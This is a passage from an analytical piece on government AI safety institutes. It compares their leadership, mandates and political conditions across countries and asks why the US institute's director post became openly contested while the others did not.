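| South Korea | Part of ETRI; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | ETRI | Kim Myuhng-joo, from 2024 | Director stayed in 2025 |
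| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024; duties in the AI Act | European Commission | Lucilla Sioli, from 2024 | Head stayed under the new Commission |
| Japan | Executive decision, 2024 | IPA, with the government | Akiko Murakami, from 2024 | No change of ruling party |
| Canada | Executive decision, 2024 | Industry department; CIFAR for the research programme | Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot (research programme) | No change of ruling party |
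| Singapore | Government designation, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Lam Kwok Yan, from 2024 | No change of ruling party |

Australia and India add little to this test. Australia's Labor government, in office since 2022, announced an institute only in November 2025. India runs its institute as a network of universities and other partners under a government programme, so the post of director matters less there.

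### What might make the post contested

Disagreement about an institute's mandate is the most natural explanation for a fight over its head, and it fits a dispute at another British body, the Alan Turing Institute. The institute, a charity that gets most of its money from the government, had worked on subjects such as health and the environment. In July 2025 Kyle pressed it to concentrate on defence and made clear that he wanted new leadership. Two months later Jean Innes, its chief executive since 2023, announced that she would step down, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Kyle could not dismiss her, but his department could threaten the institute's funding. Some of her staff had also complained to the charity regulator about how its leaders ran the institute, so Kyle may have forced out a chief executive who was already in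 trouble.

The EU AI Office counts against this explanation. In 2025 the heads of large European companies asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, the Trump administration attacked European technology rules in general, and in November the Commission itself proposed delaying parts of the act. They openly disputed what the office should enforce but left its head, Sioli, alone. Replacing her would have gained them little, because she does not decide whether the Commission fines a company or proposes changes to the act. A dispute over an institute's mandate may therefore become a dispute over its head only when the head has enough discretion to be worth removing.

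The ease of replacing a head explains even less by itself. Burns was easy to replace and was gone in four days. But Hogarth was just as easy to replace in December 2024, when Labour could have let him go by doing nothing, and he stayed. The earlier model of loyalists and experts predicts this, because ease of replacement matters only when a government wants somebody else.

A stronger explanation is that an institute's findings have started to affect which products companies can sell or how a country defends itself. Washington quarrelled over AI testing far more in the summer of 2026 than in 2024. By then, models could carry out serious cyberattacks and the government had used export controls against Anthropic, so more people had a reason to want their own person in charge. Yet the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April, the only government body outside the United States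 to do so, and no fight over its leadership followed. Burnham's letter came from directors who were almost unknown outside the field. High stakes give people a reason to fight over the post, but they must also want different things from it.

The explanation that best fits Burns's case is his time at Anthropic, a company then in court against the government. It does not explain the reported ousting of Chris Fall, who came from the Commerce Department. A company tie can also cause trouble without such a dispute. In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research, after taking a job at Anthropic. An MP had raised the conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford wanted to hold both positions at once, which is a much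 clearer conflict than having left a company before joining an institute.

British governments have been willing to appoint people who have actually left AI companies. Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she joined the institute as chief technology officer, and two years later Starmer also made her his AI adviser (Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her career shows that experience at an AI company does not by itself make an appointment contested. But OpenAI was not fighting the British government in court at the time, so her case does not show how a British minister would treat a candidate from a company that was.

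Rivalry between offices is another possible cause. With so many of them competing for control of AI policy in Washington in 2026, a director could satisfy her own department and still offend someone with more power.

By the end of the year, Britain also had several offices involved in AI, including an AI minister who attended Cabinet, an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, the institute in the Cabinet Office, and a new Cabinet committee on AI. There was no known fight over the institute's director, perhaps because the new arrangement put most of these offices close to Burnham, who also chaired the committee. Japan involves about ten ministries and agencies in its institute and gives them a joint committee. The number of offices seems to matter less than whether someone can settle their disagreements before an appointment.

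### The conditions and the countries

| Institute | Open dispute over the mandate | Easy to replace the head | Findings affect sales or security | Candidate from a company in dispute with the government | Rival offices | Post openly contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Partly, over who tests and what to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes, Burns | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Little; mostly over whether to legislate | Yes for the chair, less so for the director | Yes, security | No | Several, mostly close to the prime minister | No |
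| EU AI Office | Yes, over the AI Act | No | Yes, both | No | Some, including national regulators | No |
| South Korea | Little | Only through ETRI | Little so far | No | Several | No |
| Japan | Little | Only through IPA | Little so far | No | Several, with a joint committee | No |
| Canada | Little | Fairly | Little so far | No | Few | No |
| Singapore | Little | Only through the university | Little so far | No | Few | No |

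CAISI is the only institute in the table with an openly contested post, and the only one that met all the conditions at least in part, so it is impossible to tell from the table which conditions mattered. CAISI may also differ from the other institutes in relevant ways that the conditions don't cover.

Another difference is that Donald Trump removes officials readily. He dismissed Chris Krebs, Erika McEntarfer and the director of the NSA, none of whom ran an AI institute or came from an AI company. Perhaps CAISI's post became contested mainly for this reason, in which case another president with the same offices and equally powerful models could have made an appointment without a dispute. The table includes no other government like Trump's that could be used to test this. The Biden administration is a partial comparison, because Kelly served under it for almost a year without a public fight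 over her post, but the models of 2024 were far less dangerous and mattered to fewer agencies.

Two conditions nearly set the United States apart. The candidate came from a company at odds with the government, and nobody had settled the rivalry within the government in advance. Together, these conditions plausibly explain what happened to Burns. The government might still have hired him despite its conflict with Anthropic if everyone with influence had agreed beforehand, and a divided government might have accepted a candidate to whom nobody objected. But this explanation covers only one appointment, and it depends on unnamed officials having told the *Washington Post* the truth.

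### Ordinary careers and quiet removals

All these institutes were founded in November 2023 or later. Outside the United States, only Britain and South Korea have changed ruling parties since their institutes opened, and both incoming parties broadly supported the work. No country has yet elected a government that came to office wanting to close its AI institute or completely change what it does. Even Trump's administration kept most of the American institute's duties.

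Britain's institute had more stable leadership than the American one between 2023 and 2026, even though each had three directors, or people named as director. The British directors followed each other with hardly a gap, although an interim director held the post for about eleven months. One director left for a promotion and another returned to his old agency. In the United States, CAISI had no known director for most of the time after February 2025.

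A minister can also remove a director by promoting her. Ilott's promotion does not appear to be an example, since he remained responsible for the institute, but the public record would look much the same for a director promoted because ministers found her inconvenient.

Whether outsiders hear about a dispute depends on who is willing to talk. Burns left his post in a city full of political reporters. Britain's institute changed directors in September 2025 and did not confirm it until a specialist reporter asked in October. If a university in Singapore or an agency in Japan quietly removed the head of its AI institute after a call from a minister, the only public sign might be a new name on a web page.
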